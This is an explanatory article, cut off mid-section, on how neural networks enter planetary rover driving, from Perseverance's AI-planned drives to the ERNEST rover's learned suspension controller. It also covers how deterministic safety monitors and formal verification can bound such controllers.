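# Neural-network decision making in planetary rovers and how a separate safety partition can bound it

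## How planetary rovers drive and where neural networks enter

A planetary rover is a wheeled robot that carries cameras, instruments and tools across the surface of another world. NASA has landed five on Mars. The first, Sojourner, covered about 100 m in 1997. The latest, Perseverance, landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. By 11 October 2026 it had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Mars rovers for NASA. The software that steers rovers has mostly consisted of rules that engineers wrote and can read, but engineers are now trying neural networks for parts of the work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, adjusted during training on examples. It can handle ground for which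 nobody has managed to write good rules, but nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a situation it has not met. One response is to leave the network unproven and put a small, separate and predictable part of the control system between it and the motors.

A Mars rover has to make some driving decisions itself, because radio signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer it in real time. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). If the delay is 20 minutes and a driver on Earth orders a stop as soon as a picture shows a dangerous rock, the order arrives 40 minutes after the camera took the picture. Perseverance averages about 93 m an hour in its self-driving mode, so it would have driven about 60 m further by then.

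The Perseverance team also has few chances to communicate with the rover, so it has to send instructions for one or more sols (Martian days) at a time (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022, *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*). For 28 years, human drivers have therefore planned rover routes as chains of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. NASA says they usually place waypoints no more than 100 m apart to avoid hazards. A mistake can permanently end a rover's driving. Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

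### From orbital image to wheel command

JPL's human drivers, called rover planners, start with detailed overhead images from HiRISE, a camera aboard NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and slopes from elevation models. They combine these with pictures from the rover's own cameras to set waypoints. They also mark keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter, and keep-in zones, which limit where its self-driving software may choose routes. The planners turn all this into commands, test them in a simulation and send them to Mars over the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas.

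The rover's own navigation software, AutoNav, drives it between waypoints. Perseverance's version uses a path planner called Enhanced Navigation (ENav). According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation (Pre-Print Version)* (2020), ENav starts from stereo images, which are pairs of pictures from two side-by-side cameras, and maintains a "2.5D" map that stores one height for each patch of ground. Each scan ahead yields about 600,000 measurement points, compared with 20 for Sojourner. Mars Daily reports that the scan reaches up to 15 m.

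The software then plans a path across that map. A NASA JPL summary of navigation research describes a fixed tree of arcs and turns that branches into hundreds of candidate paths. The software quickly computes a basic score for each candidate, which includes the time the motors would need and the distance that would remain to the goal. It ranks the candidates from best to worst and runs a slower, fixed clearance check on only the most promising ones. It then sends the best manoeuvre that passes to the steering and drive motors as a command. The rover does most of this while rolling, and repeats it until it reaches the waypoint.

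Meanwhile, a second process checks whether the rover is moving as commanded. Visual odometry tracks ground features from one image to the next and calculates the distance travelled. Slip is the amount by which this distance falls short of the distance the wheels turned. If slip exceeds a set limit, or if visual odometry fails too often, the drive ends in a fault and the rover waits for instructions from Earth.

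By sol 1710 (11 December 2025), Perseverance had driven 31.9 of its 42.3 km, about 75%, in the mode in which it steers around obstacles by itself. Another 23% was in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth regardless of what the onboard image processing finds. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which gives this breakdown, also states that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, but the 75% figure is the better measure of how much the rover controls its own wheels. The two figures are probably consistent, because the rover can map the terrain without having authority to change its path, and JPL's October 2026 release describes AutoNav as evaluating the terrain over more than 90% of the distance.

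### Four places for a neural network

A neural network can enter this chain when people plan the route on Earth, taking orbital images and slope data and returning waypoints. This was done for two Perseverance drives on Mars in December 2025.

Terrain recognition is another candidate for a neural network, which labels the ground as bedrock, boulders, sand ripples and so on for other software or people to use. In the December 2025 drives, an AI model on Earth did this from orbital pictures as a step towards the waypoints. Aboard Perseverance, the hazard detection that Maimone and colleagues describe works on geometry, using stereo vision to find shapes that the rover should not drive over. Shape can be a poor guide to traction. At Summerland Trail, on the way up the crater rim, the team faced a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that they had judged simple to cross, partly because it looked like ground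 that Perseverance and its predecessor Curiosity had crossed before. The soil was far less cohesive than they expected, and drive after drive faulted because of wheel slip. Better terrain recognition might help in such cases, but experienced people misjudged this ground, and a network trained on similar pictures could easily reproduce the same error.

A network can also rank the candidate paths. The clearance check takes a lot of computing, so a planner that puts good paths near the top of the list saves time and is less likely to stop before finding one. In the version that NASA JPL (2021) describes, engineers ran the clearance check many times on artificial terrain and trained a network to predict its result at every cell of the map, for several headings. Over 1,500 simulated runs for each planner, the success rate on complex terrain rose from 69.9% to 78.8%. The system was also tested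 on terrain data that Perseverance had collected on sols 122 and 178, but it did not steer the rover. The original clearance check still runs after the ranking, so a bad ranking wastes time or leaves the rover without a path but does not by itself send it over a rock.

Finally, a network can control the wheels and suspension directly, turning sensor readings into motor commands many times a minute or even many times a second. Researchers have developed such networks for JPL's experimental ERNEST rover, among others, but have so far used them only on Earth.

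The closer a network sits to the motors, the fewer checks come after it. Human reviewers, a simulation, AutoNav and the slip limits can still catch a bad waypoint, and the clearance check can still catch a bad ranking. Only checks that engineers have deliberately added after the network can catch a bad motor command.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December, following waypoints that a generative AI had produced. The second drive took two and a half hours, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). NASA describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. JPL led the work with the AI company Anthropic, using its Claude models, which can interpret both images and text.

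The model used HiRISE images and slope data from elevation models to identify bedrock, outcrops, hazardous boulder fields and sand ripples, and then generated a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Mars Exploration Rover mission of Spirit and Opportunity.

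The AI generated the waypoints "without the input of human route planners", as NASA's release puts it, but people did plan part of the drive. According to the route-map caption in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the rover drivers determined the opening stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes to the route. In one place, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers split the route there more finely.

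Perseverance, rather than Claude, steered between the waypoints. The rover selected its path from several options, as NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows in an animation, and had to stay inside the keep-in zones. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. That may well be right, but two drives are a small sample, and in October 2026 *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) still described generative route planning as something the team was exploring.

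Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through its "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the quantities the rover transmits about its state. NASA says this was to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

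Engineers run this check before the drive. It suits a waypoint plan because the full list of commands exists before the rover moves, so engineers on Earth have time to examine it with large computers. The check's weakness is that it tests the commands against the planners' understanding of Mars, which may be wrong. A simulation based on the team's first view of Summerland Trail would have approved drives that then failed on the real slope.

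During the drive, a safety partition checks each command against current sensor readings, with little time and a small computer. There is really no alternative to this kind of check for a network that commands the wheels directly. Nobody can review its commands in advance, because they depend on sensor readings that do not exist yet when the plan leaves Earth.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

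Perseverance also carries the On Board Planner, which press reports describe as artificial intelligence and which is easy to confuse with the driving software. It schedules when the rover wakes, heats its motors, takes pictures, drives and sleeps, but it does not choose where the wheels go. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) reports that this "AI-based" system has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Three of the people behind the system, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), use the same label in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.

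The On Board Planner reduces the time a rover wastes between activities. Mission teams used to give each activity a fixed start time and a cautiously long duration. Gaines and colleagues cite a study of several Curiosity campaigns in which activities finished more than 20% early on average, leaving the rover awake and idle until the next start time. The planner moves activities when they don't go as predicted. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends sufficiently early or late, and at intervals set by a timer.

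Gaines and colleagues call the method a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". The scheduler takes activities in order of priority. For each one, it finds times that satisfy the activity's constraints, then checks whether the necessary heating fits and whether the battery allows the rover to be awake. If everything fits, it schedules the activity and does not move or delete it again in that round. For example, if a drive has taken the early afternoon and a less important imaging task now fits nowhere, the scheduler leaves the imaging task out, even if shifting the drive by ten minutes would have made room for both. This keeps the computation small, but the schedule can be worse than the best possible one.

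The scheduler is AI in an older sense, a search procedure that engineers wrote out step by step. It is not a neural network, and neither Gaines and colleagues nor Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes any learned part in it. This makes some kinds of analysis easier than they would be on a neural network. Chien reports a formula for how the running time grows with the number of activities, and a proof that the scheduler always finishes, which shows that each of its parts has a bounded input. The team replaced one numerical routine with a table partly to guarantee that the scheduler would finish. They also built a statistical model to predict how long each scheduling run would take, but left it off the rover because the benefit did not justify the extra software and verification work.

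The planner entered regular operations on 5 October 2023. By 25 September 2025 it had executed 384 plans over 656 sols, during which the rover drove 17.4 km. This record is good evidence that a mission can hand decisions to onboard software after careful testing, but it is not evidence about neural networks, and the 10% gain in productivity should not count as an argument for letting one drive the rover.

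### Policy, primary controller, monitor, backup controller

A policy is a function that turns what the rover senses into a command, and here it is a neural network. The primary controller contains this network and normally drives the rover, but it is unverified. The safety partition is an isolated, deterministic part of the control system, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. It checks every command and is the only part that can send commands to the motors. Inside it, the monitor determines whether each command may pass. If the monitor rejects the primary controller, a simple, verified backup controller takes over. On a rover, the backup controller might only brake and hold the rover still.

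Suppose a rover's tilt must never exceed 24 degrees, the limit Verma gives for Perseverance as of October 2026 (it was 16 at landing). The other numbers in this example are invented. The rover is tilted 21 degrees on a slope that gets steeper, and the network commands it to roll forward 10 cm. The monitor calculates that the move could add at most 1.5 degrees and that braking afterwards could add another 0.5 as the wheels settle. The worst case is 23 degrees, so the monitor allows the command. If the move does add 1.5 degrees, the rover is at 22.5 degrees when the network commands another 10 cm. This second move could bring the tilt to 24 degrees, which is within the limit, but braking afterwards could bring it to 24.5. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup controller brakes immediately, which could raise the tilt to at most 23 degrees.

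The result would have been the same whether the network gave that command because it misread a shadow or because radiation flipped a bit in its memory. The monitor's check relied on a correct tilt reading and the two figures of 1.5 and 0.5 degrees. If the soil gives way and 10 cm of driving can add 4 degrees of tilt, the monitor will pass a command that breaks the rule.

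## Terrain-handling modes and how one network can contain several

How much a rover tilts during the next 10 cm of driving depends on both the ground and how the rover moves over it. A terrain-handling mode is a way of moving that suits one kind of ground. On flat, firm ground, a rover can simply roll. At a step, it may have to climb wheel by wheel. On a slope of loose sand, it may do best to crawl, using some wheels as anchors while the suspension pulls the body forward.

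Engineers use the word "mode" for three things that anyone verifying a rover needs to distinguish. A mode can be a mechanical setting, such as whether the suspension swings freely or a motor drives it. It can be one of several controllers, chosen by a terrain classifier (software that sorts the ground into a few categories). Or it can be a pattern of behaviour that people observe in the rover, although the controller contains no label or switch for it. One neural network can produce several such patterns. JPL's ERNEST rover has a mechanical setting and a network with unlabelled patterns, but its designers deliberately left out the terrain classifier.

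### Wheel-walking and crawling

NASA's Mars rovers have passive suspensions, whose unpowered struts and pivots let the wheels follow the ground. These rovers can move forward only by turning their wheels, which may spin and dig in on loose sand. Nayar, Bouton and colleagues (2023), in *Steep terrain mobility for Mars and the Moon*, report that this design is limited to slopes of less than 15 degrees on loose soil.

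Motors in the suspension can also help a rover move through sand, because a wheel that stays still gives the rest of the rover something to push or pull against. The European Space Agency's (ESA) Rosalind Franklin rover has a mode for this called wheel-walking. Motors in the legs move the wheels forward in step with the wheels' rotation, which avoids slip. ESA's *Rover escapes from sand trap* (2021) describes a test in which a replica started with its front two wheels almost completely buried and got out, taking about 20 minutes to cover 2 m. A master's thesis from the German Aerospace Center, *3D Kinematic Modeling and Evaluation of Rough-Terrain Locomotion Modes*, reports that wheel-walking took a similar rover up a 30-degree slope with 70% slip, whereas normal driving failed at 21 degrees.

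ESA's test also shows that a mode can work badly on ground it wasn't tuned for. Engineers had tuned the sequence for steep, loose slopes, so after each leg movement the wheel turned briefly to dig in. Once the front four wheels had good traction on firmer ground, the back wheels began to drag. The rover was apparently on two kinds of ground at once, so no single terrain label would have suited all six wheels.

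Crawling gaits rely more on the suspension and less on the wheels. Shrivastava, Karsai and colleagues (2020), in *Material remodeling and unconventional gaits facilitate locomotion of a robophysical rover*, tested one on a small four-wheeled robot in a bed of poppy seeds. Each wheel swept backward through the grains for 2.7 seconds, then lifted and swung forward in 0.9 seconds, and the four wheels took turns. When the robot only spun its wheels, it got stuck at every angle they tried, including on level ground. The crawling gait then got it moving again on slopes of up to 15 degrees. The gait was a fixed sequence that used no sensor readings.

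In both cases engineers wrote the gait in advance, so anyone can read the sequence and know when it is running.

### The ERNEST rover and its network

ERNEST (Exploration Rover for Navigating Extreme Sloped Terrain) is a 75 kg prototype with four wheels, each 34 cm across. *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues, 2026) describes the rover and the network that drives it.

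Two motorised joints connect ERNEST's front wheels to the rest of its body. The yaw joint turns the front axle left and right, which steers the rover and can place one front wheel ahead of the other. The roll joint twists the axle sideways, which shifts weight from one diagonal pair of wheels to the other. Using both joints, the rover can lift any one wheel off the ground.

A clutch connects the roll motor to the axle. When two pins slide into their holes, the motor controls the roll angle. When the pins retract, the axle swings freely and the rover has a passive suspension, which uses less energy but can't handle ground as difficult. Each state is a mechanical mode that sensors on the hardware can check. The network doesn't operate the clutch. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026), the team is starting a project to combine decisions about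 when and how to use the active suspension with longer-range navigation.

The network has 45 inputs:

| Input | Count |
|---|---|
| Heading error relative to the desired path | 1 |
| Sideways distance from the path | 1 |
| Roll and pitch of the body | 2 |
| Positions of the yaw and roll joints | 2 |
| Forces and torques at the four wheels | 24 |
| Terrain height at points in front of the wheels | 12 |
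| The command the rover is currently carrying out | 3 |

These feed two layers of 512 units each, followed by three outputs: the rover's forward speed and the turning speeds of the suspension's yaw and roll joints. The network has about 288,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of current AI. The forward speed ranges from 0 to 0.2 m/s, with no reverse because the cameras face forward. The yaw joint can turn at up to 20 degrees a second in either direction and the roll joint at up to 10. The network runs twice a second, so one decision can command at most 10 cm of forward travel, 10 degrees of yaw and 5 degrees of roll. A fixed calculation then sets how fast each wheel turns to match the three outputs without sliding sideways.

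The terrain heights come from a stereo map that updates once every two seconds, so the network makes about four decisions for each new map. The force readings let it react to changes the map doesn't show, such as a rock that shifts under a wheel. Bouton and colleagues compared networks with different sets of inputs on a simulated slope that gradually steepened to 25 degrees, with ten training runs for each set. Only the networks with both the terrain heights and the full force readings learned the best crawling gait.

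The network has no memory apart from the last command, which it receives as an input, so it keeps no record that the rover is "crawling" or "climbing a step". It computes each move from the current joint positions, wheel forces, terrain heights and last command, using the same calculation whether the rover is crawling or rolling. Without the last command as an input, the real rover tended to get caught in repetitive cycles on soft soil.

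### Four specialists and one merged network

Bouton and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts the network towards commands that lead to higher total reward. They did this in DARTS, JPL's physics simulator. The reward for each half-second step is

R = 2 (Δs/Δt) − 0.1 δ² − 0.0001 |τ|

where Δs is the progress along the path in metres, Δt is 0.5 seconds, δ is the sideways distance from the path in metres and τ is the torque in the roll joint in newton-metres. Driving along the path at the full 0.2 m/s earns 0.4. Being half a metre off the path costs 0.025, and a torque of 100 newton-metres costs 0.01, so progress matters far more than the rest.

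The reward contains no term for tilt, slip or sinkage. A rover that tips over or gets stuck loses reward only because it stops making progress. This is a sensible way to teach climbing, but it gives engineers no reason to expect the network to stay within a tilt limit they set later.

Training on every kind of terrain at once didn't work. Bouton and colleagues suspect that a network gradually loses its ability to learn when it has to explore so many situations together. They therefore started with four separate networks, one for each class of terrain:

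- Rock fields had up to one rock for every two square metres, with rocks 20 to 60 cm high.
- Steps were 20 to 30 cm high, against a wheel diameter of 34 cm.
- Ripples came in rows of four, 10 to 30 cm high and 60 cm to 1 m apart.
- Slopes rose at 15 to 30 degrees.

The simulator generated new terrain and varied the rover's starting direction for every trial. The training program regularly replaced the network's command with a random one to discover new movements. Each random command had a 50% chance of continuing into the next step, so some lasted long enough to have a visible effect. With six simulations running for each terrain class, the four networks took about 24 hours to train on a computing cluster.

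The team then discarded the four networks but kept the most recent million experience samples from each terrain class. Each sample consists of the 45 inputs, the command, the reward and the 45 inputs half a second later. They trained one new network on the pooled four million samples in about 15 minutes, without further simulation. The 45 inputs don't include the terrain class, so the new network had to learn a single function that gives good commands for all four classes.

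Bouton and colleagues merged the four specialists into one network rather than keeping them separate and adding a terrain classifier to switch between them. They did this because merging removes the need for classification and switching, and because they wanted smooth transitions between kinds of ground. ESA's dragging wheels suggest that this is an advantage. However, the hardware tests compare the merged network with a passive suspension, not with four specialists switched by a classifier, so they can't show how much merging helped or hurt.

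### Tests on the real rover

The merged network drove the real ERNEST over an obstacle course without further training. It received a path of straight segments but no map of the terrain in advance.

In the rock field, the yaw joint turned left and right as the rover approached rocks, so that the wheels climbed one at a time. The roll joint kept adjusting the front axle, and no wheel hung in the air. At a step as high as a wheel, the rover again climbed one wheel at a time, and the roll joint reversed its torque to help each wheel in turn.

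The team also built a Bickler trap, a row of rocks that the rover can straddle. With a passive suspension, ERNEST's front wheels got over the rocks but its rear wheels couldn't follow. When the rover reversed, the front wheels couldn't climb back, so it was stuck. The network got the rover across by twisting the suspension until one rear wheel stood on top of the rocks, then reversing the roll joint to lift the last wheel over. The training terrain didn't explicitly include this obstacle, so the crossing is the paper's best evidence that the network learned something more general than four separate techniques.

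The ripples, made of a Martian sand simulant, were 80 cm apart and about 28 cm high. ERNEST's front and rear axles are 86 cm apart, so all four wheels can face uphill at once. The network placed one front wheel beyond a crest, put weight on it and pulled the rover forward against it. If the wheel hadn't reached far enough, the network sometimes pushed it further before pulling and sometimes switched to the opposite wheel.

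On a 20-degree slope of the same material, the rover crawled. It shifted its weight from left to right and back while the yaw joint pulled the body uphill. Bouton had helped to propose this gait years earlier, but nobody programmed it into the network. Bouton and colleagues compared the result with ERNEST's own passive suspension:

| Measure on the 20-degree slope | Sand | Passive suspension | Neural network |
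|---|---|---|---|
| Travel reduction | Dry | 81.9% | 43.0% |
| Travel reduction | Wet | 100% | 30.0% |
| Cost of transport, mWh per metre per kg | Dry | 21.3 | 13.4 |
| Cost of transport, mWh per metre per kg | Wet | Infinite | 12.8 |

Travel reduction is the share of the expected distance that the rover fails to cover. On dry sand, when the rover should have moved 10 m uphill, it moved 1.8 m with the passive suspension and 5.7 m with the network. Cost of transport is the energy the motors use per metre and per kilogram of rover. Multiplied by the rover's mass, it comes to about 1.6 watt-hours per metre on dry sand with the passive suspension and 1.0 with the network, a saving of 37% even though the network runs two extra motors. On wet sand, the rover with the passive suspension shook, dug itself in and made no progress.

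These are good results, but Bouton and colleagues give no success rates for the obstacles, so the results don't show how often the network fails. They conclude that a four-wheeled rover like ERNEST can outperform a six-wheeled passive one, which may be true, but they measured it against a four-wheeled passive rover. The wet sand was outside the training conditions, but its extra cohesion made crawling easier, so the test is weak evidence of how the network would handle soil that is looser than expected.

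In the slope test, the network kept the roll torque close to the point where a wheel would lift off the ground, because the crawl works by unloading the advancing wheel. A safety monitor that required a comfortable margin of weight on every wheel would therefore interfere with the movement that gets the rover up the slope.

ERNEST also drove about 26 km in the Californian desert in March 2026, but this drive shouldn't count as evidence about the network. NASA describes it as a test of autonomy software for a possible lunar mission and doesn't mention the network. The rover also reached 1 km/h (0.28 m/s), which is above the network's limit of 0.2 m/s.

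### Simulated soil that keeps its shape

The biggest known weakness of the training is the soil. DARTS uses the Bekker-Wong model, a set of formulas that estimate the forces on a wheel from how deep it sinks and how much it slips. The central formula for grip is

S = (c + p tan φ)(1 − e^(−j/K))

Here S is the shear stress with which the soil resists the wheel, p is the pressure of the wheel on the soil and j is how far the soil has sheared. The cohesion c, the friction angle φ and K are properties of the soil. For the imitation Martian sand, they are 2,000 pascals, 35 degrees and 2.54 cm. At a pressure of 10,000 pascals, the soil resists with about 5,700 pascals after 2.54 cm of shearing and 8,800 after 10 cm. At any fixed pressure, the resistance keeps rising with shearing toward a ceiling, which is 9,000 pascals in this example.

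A real wheel that keeps spinning throws sand out from under itself and sinks. The simulator doesn't remove soil or track where wheels have been, so each wheel meets untouched ground even if another wheel has just passed over it. The simulated rover therefore can't dig itself into a rut. Bouton and colleagues recognised this early on as a significant gap between simulation and reality, but accepted it because the formulas run faster than real time, which reinforcement learning needs. They also note that the gap can make training harder, since a simulated rover can't flatten a bump by driving over it.

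The poppy-seed experiments suggest that the gap matters particularly for crawling. Shrivastava and colleagues measured lower pulling forces when a wheel swept through grains that earlier sweeps had disturbed. A crawling rover that makes little progress keeps disturbing the same patch of soil, so it may lose grip when the simulator would predict no change.

In *Explore Where It Matters*, Levy, Bouton and colleagues (2026) got ERNEST stuck in this way. Unlike the merged network, their controller predicts the results of possible commands with a neural network, picks commands with good predicted results and keeps adjusting the network as the rover drives. They deliberately trained one version without slopes and another on slopes with so much grip that the suspension never had to help. Both versions failed at first on a real 15-degree slope of damp sand, with the rover ending up stuck in its own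 ruts or outside the test area. The version trained on grippy slopes reached the top on its third attempt, and the one trained without slopes did so by its fifth.

The early failures show that ruts can trap this rover on a gentler slope than the one the June network climbed. Since Levy and colleagues chose bad training conditions on purpose, the failures don't show that the June network would also get stuck there. The recovery is impressive, but it depended on having several attempts. A rover on Mars might not get a second attempt, because nobody can pull it out of a rut.

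The recovery also shows a mode appearing after deployment. In the version trained on grippy slopes, the yaw joint barely moved on the first attempt, but by the third it swung widely from side to side as the rover crawled. The network had changed without anyone adding a crawling controller, so a test or proof about the network before the first attempt wouldn't automatically apply to the one that reached the top.

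### Labelled modes and merged modes

The most important distinction for verification is between explicit modes, where a label shows which mode is active, and implicit modes, which exist only as patterns in the controller's behaviour. Most of the evidence on explicit modes comes from legged robots, so it applies only partly to rovers.

*VOCALoco* (Wu, Danesh and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit switch to choose between a four-legged robot's separate policies for walking, climbing stairs and descending them. For each policy, one small network predicts the chance that the robot can move 1.5 m forward safely, and another predicts the energy it would use. The switch rejects any policy whose predicted chance is below a threshold, 95% for walking and 92.5% for stairs, and then picks the remaining policy with the lowest predicted energy use. If no policy passes, the robot stops. The switch changes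 policy only after ten consecutive predictions agree, which takes a fifth of a second and prevents rapid toggling.

With explicit modes, an engineer can read these predictions in a log and see why the robot switched or stopped. The modes also helped in simulation, where the robot halted at stairs that were too high, while an earlier policy without a switch kept going and got stuck or crashed. However, raising a threshold so that the robot attempts fewer stairs it can't climb also makes it refuse more stairs that it could.

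The predictors in the switch are also neural networks, so someone still has to verify them. Their input is the shape of the ground, which was a poor indicator of the soil at Summerland Trail. A similar switch on a rover could select ordinary rolling there with high confidence.

Transitions need checking too. On real stairs, Wu and colleagues' robot switched back to walking while its hind legs were still on the last step. This caused no trouble because the walking policy could lift the legs clear. With four specialists, there are 12 possible switches from one to another, and each could happen with the robot in an awkward position.

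In *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025), specialist policies succeeded in 77.6% of trials on a simulated 65 m track, compared with 61.6% for a single general policy. But the simulator gave the switch the true terrain type, which no real robot has, so the result doesn't establish that specialists would do better in practice. Wrong terrain labels can also damage specialists that keep learning. *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) notes that a flat-ground model stops being a specialist if the robot also trains it on rough ground.

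Specialists can also do badly on ground that none of them has seen. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) compares specialists behind a switch, specialists merged into one network by distillation (training the new network to imitate them), and a group of networks trained together. On one type of unfamiliar terrain, the error in following the commanded speed was 0.18 to 0.27 with the switch, 0.41 to 0.76 after distillation, and at most 0.11 for the networks trained together. Merging specialists therefore doesn't guarantee good control on new ground. ERNEST's network learned from the specialists' pooled experience, not just from copying their commands, which may help, but only tests on new terrain can show this.

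Li, Zhai and colleagues (2026) took an intermediate approach in *MUJICA*, training one network to control a robot with wheels on its legs as it drives, climbs high platforms and gets up after a fall. An extra input labels the skill to use, and a second learned program sets that label. Engineers can record the label and test each skill separately. But the same weights produce all three skills, and nothing guarantees that the robot's movement matches the label.

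ERNEST's merged network has no switch that could select the wrong controller. Its output changes continuously with its inputs, so it can change steeply but can't jump from one controller's command to another's. The network can still fail to distinguish terrains, however. If a rigid slope and a soft slope produce the same 45 inputs, the network gives the same command on both, even if that command suits only one of them. Bouton and colleagues list this kind of ambiguity as something to improve, possibly by giving the network a longer history of sensor readings.

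When a classifier makes this mistake, engineers can see the wrong label in the log, but with the merged network they see only three speeds, which may look reasonable. They also cannot find the boundary between "sand" and "rock" by examining the network, because each of its 1,024 internal units is either active or inactive, and the combinations divide the possible inputs into an enormous number of regions, none of which corresponds to a named terrain. This is one reason formal verification of a network is hard, and Bouton and colleagues call it an important open challenge for future missions.

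People can still label the behaviour from outside, as Levy and colleagues did when they recognised crawling in the movement of the yaw joint. This works well for analysing a test afterwards, but it is less useful during a drive because the pattern takes time to appear and the classifier that recognises it can make mistakes.

Explicit modes are therefore easier to test and diagnose, which is a good reason to prefer them if performance is similar. They are much less helpful to a monitor that has to apply different safe sets in different modes. If the monitor relaxes a limit because the primary controller has reported "crawling", the rover's safety depends on a label from unverified software. ERNEST's merged network provides no label. In both cases the monitor needs to base its limits on things it can measure independently, such as clutch position, joint angles, tilt and the forces on the wheels.

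## What verifying the network itself can and cannot show

Verifying a neural network means proving that it has some property for every input in a range, not just for the inputs engineers tested. Computers can now find many such proofs automatically. How much a proof helps a rover depends on the property proved, and people can easily mistake a property of the network for a property of the rover.

The easiest thing to prove is that the network's output stays within certain limits. The simplest such limit, a fixed speed range, is built into ERNEST's network. Its last layer uses the tanh function, which always gives a number between −1 and 1, and a fixed scaling converts that number to a forward speed between 0 and 0.2 m/s, whatever the input. This limit does not protect a rover at the edge of a drop, where even 0.1 m/s is too fast.

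It is much harder to determine whether the rover stays safe with the network driving it, because safety also depends on the suspension, the sensors and the ground. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) argued that output limits are too simple to capture the safety of a robot. They instead calculated the starting positions from which a robot steered by a network using laser scanner data would never hit an obstacle.

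Even a proof about the whole rover cannot ensure its safety if the written requirement is wrong. Engineers might correctly prove that a rover never tilts beyond 24 degrees, yet still lose it because it can slide into a crater at 20. No calculation on the network's weights can show whether 24 degrees was the right limit. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking a system against the written requirement, and "validation" to mean checking it against its intended purpose. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for space systems that adapt after launch, argues that validation matters more for such systems because their behaviour emerges from interactions and can vary from one scenario to another.

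### Bound propagation through a small network

Most networks that people try to verify, including ERNEST's, consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that could result.

Take an invented network with two ReLU units. Its input d is the clear distance to the next rock, between 0 and 2 m, and its output v is the forward speed in m/s:

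h₁ = max(0, d − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, d − 1.5)

v = 0.1 (h₁ − h₂)

The rover stands still when the rock is within 50 cm, speeds up as the distance grows, and levels off at 0.1 m/s once the rock is 1.5 m away. The engineers want to prove that its speed v never exceeds 0.12 m/s.

The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Over the whole range of d, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives an upper bound of 0.15 m/s on the speed, so the proof fails. This combination can't happen, because h₁ reaches 1.5 only when d is 2 m, and at that distance h₂ is 0.5.

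A better method keeps track of how both units depend on d by bounding each one with straight lines. Across the range, h₁ is at most 0.75d and h₂ is at least 0.75(d − 1.5). Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels d and gives h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1.125, so v is at most 0.1125 m/s and the proof succeeds. The lower bound on h₂ would be valid with any slope from 0 to 1, but either extreme would have given 0.15 m/s again, so a good verifier searches for the best slope.

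To prove the exact limit of 0.1 m/s, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If d is at most 1.5 m, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so v is at most 0.1 m/s. If d is more than 1.5 m, both units are active and v = 0.1[(d − 0.5) − (d − 1.5)] = 0.1 m/s.

The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds a network's output with adjustable lines and repeatedly splits the problem into smaller pieces. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" means that the bounds were still too loose when the verifier stopped, not that the network is unsafe.

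Splitting makes verification slow. ERNEST's network has 1,024 ReLU units, so in the worst case a verifier would have to check 2^1,024 (roughly 10^308) combinations of active and inactive units. Over a small range of inputs, most units stay either active or inactive throughout, so only a few need splitting. Current tools could probably prove useful facts about ERNEST's network over such ranges, for example that an error of 1 cm in one terrain height never swings the yaw joint from full left to full right. Proofs over a range wide enough to include every sand ripple would be much harder.

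### Working backwards from a collision

With the network in the loop, each command moves the rover and so changes the network's next inputs. Analysis can work forwards from a set of starting states, calculating step by step everywhere the rover could go. It can also work backwards from the failures to find every state from which the rover could end up in one. These states form the backward reachable set, and the rover is safe if it starts outside that set.

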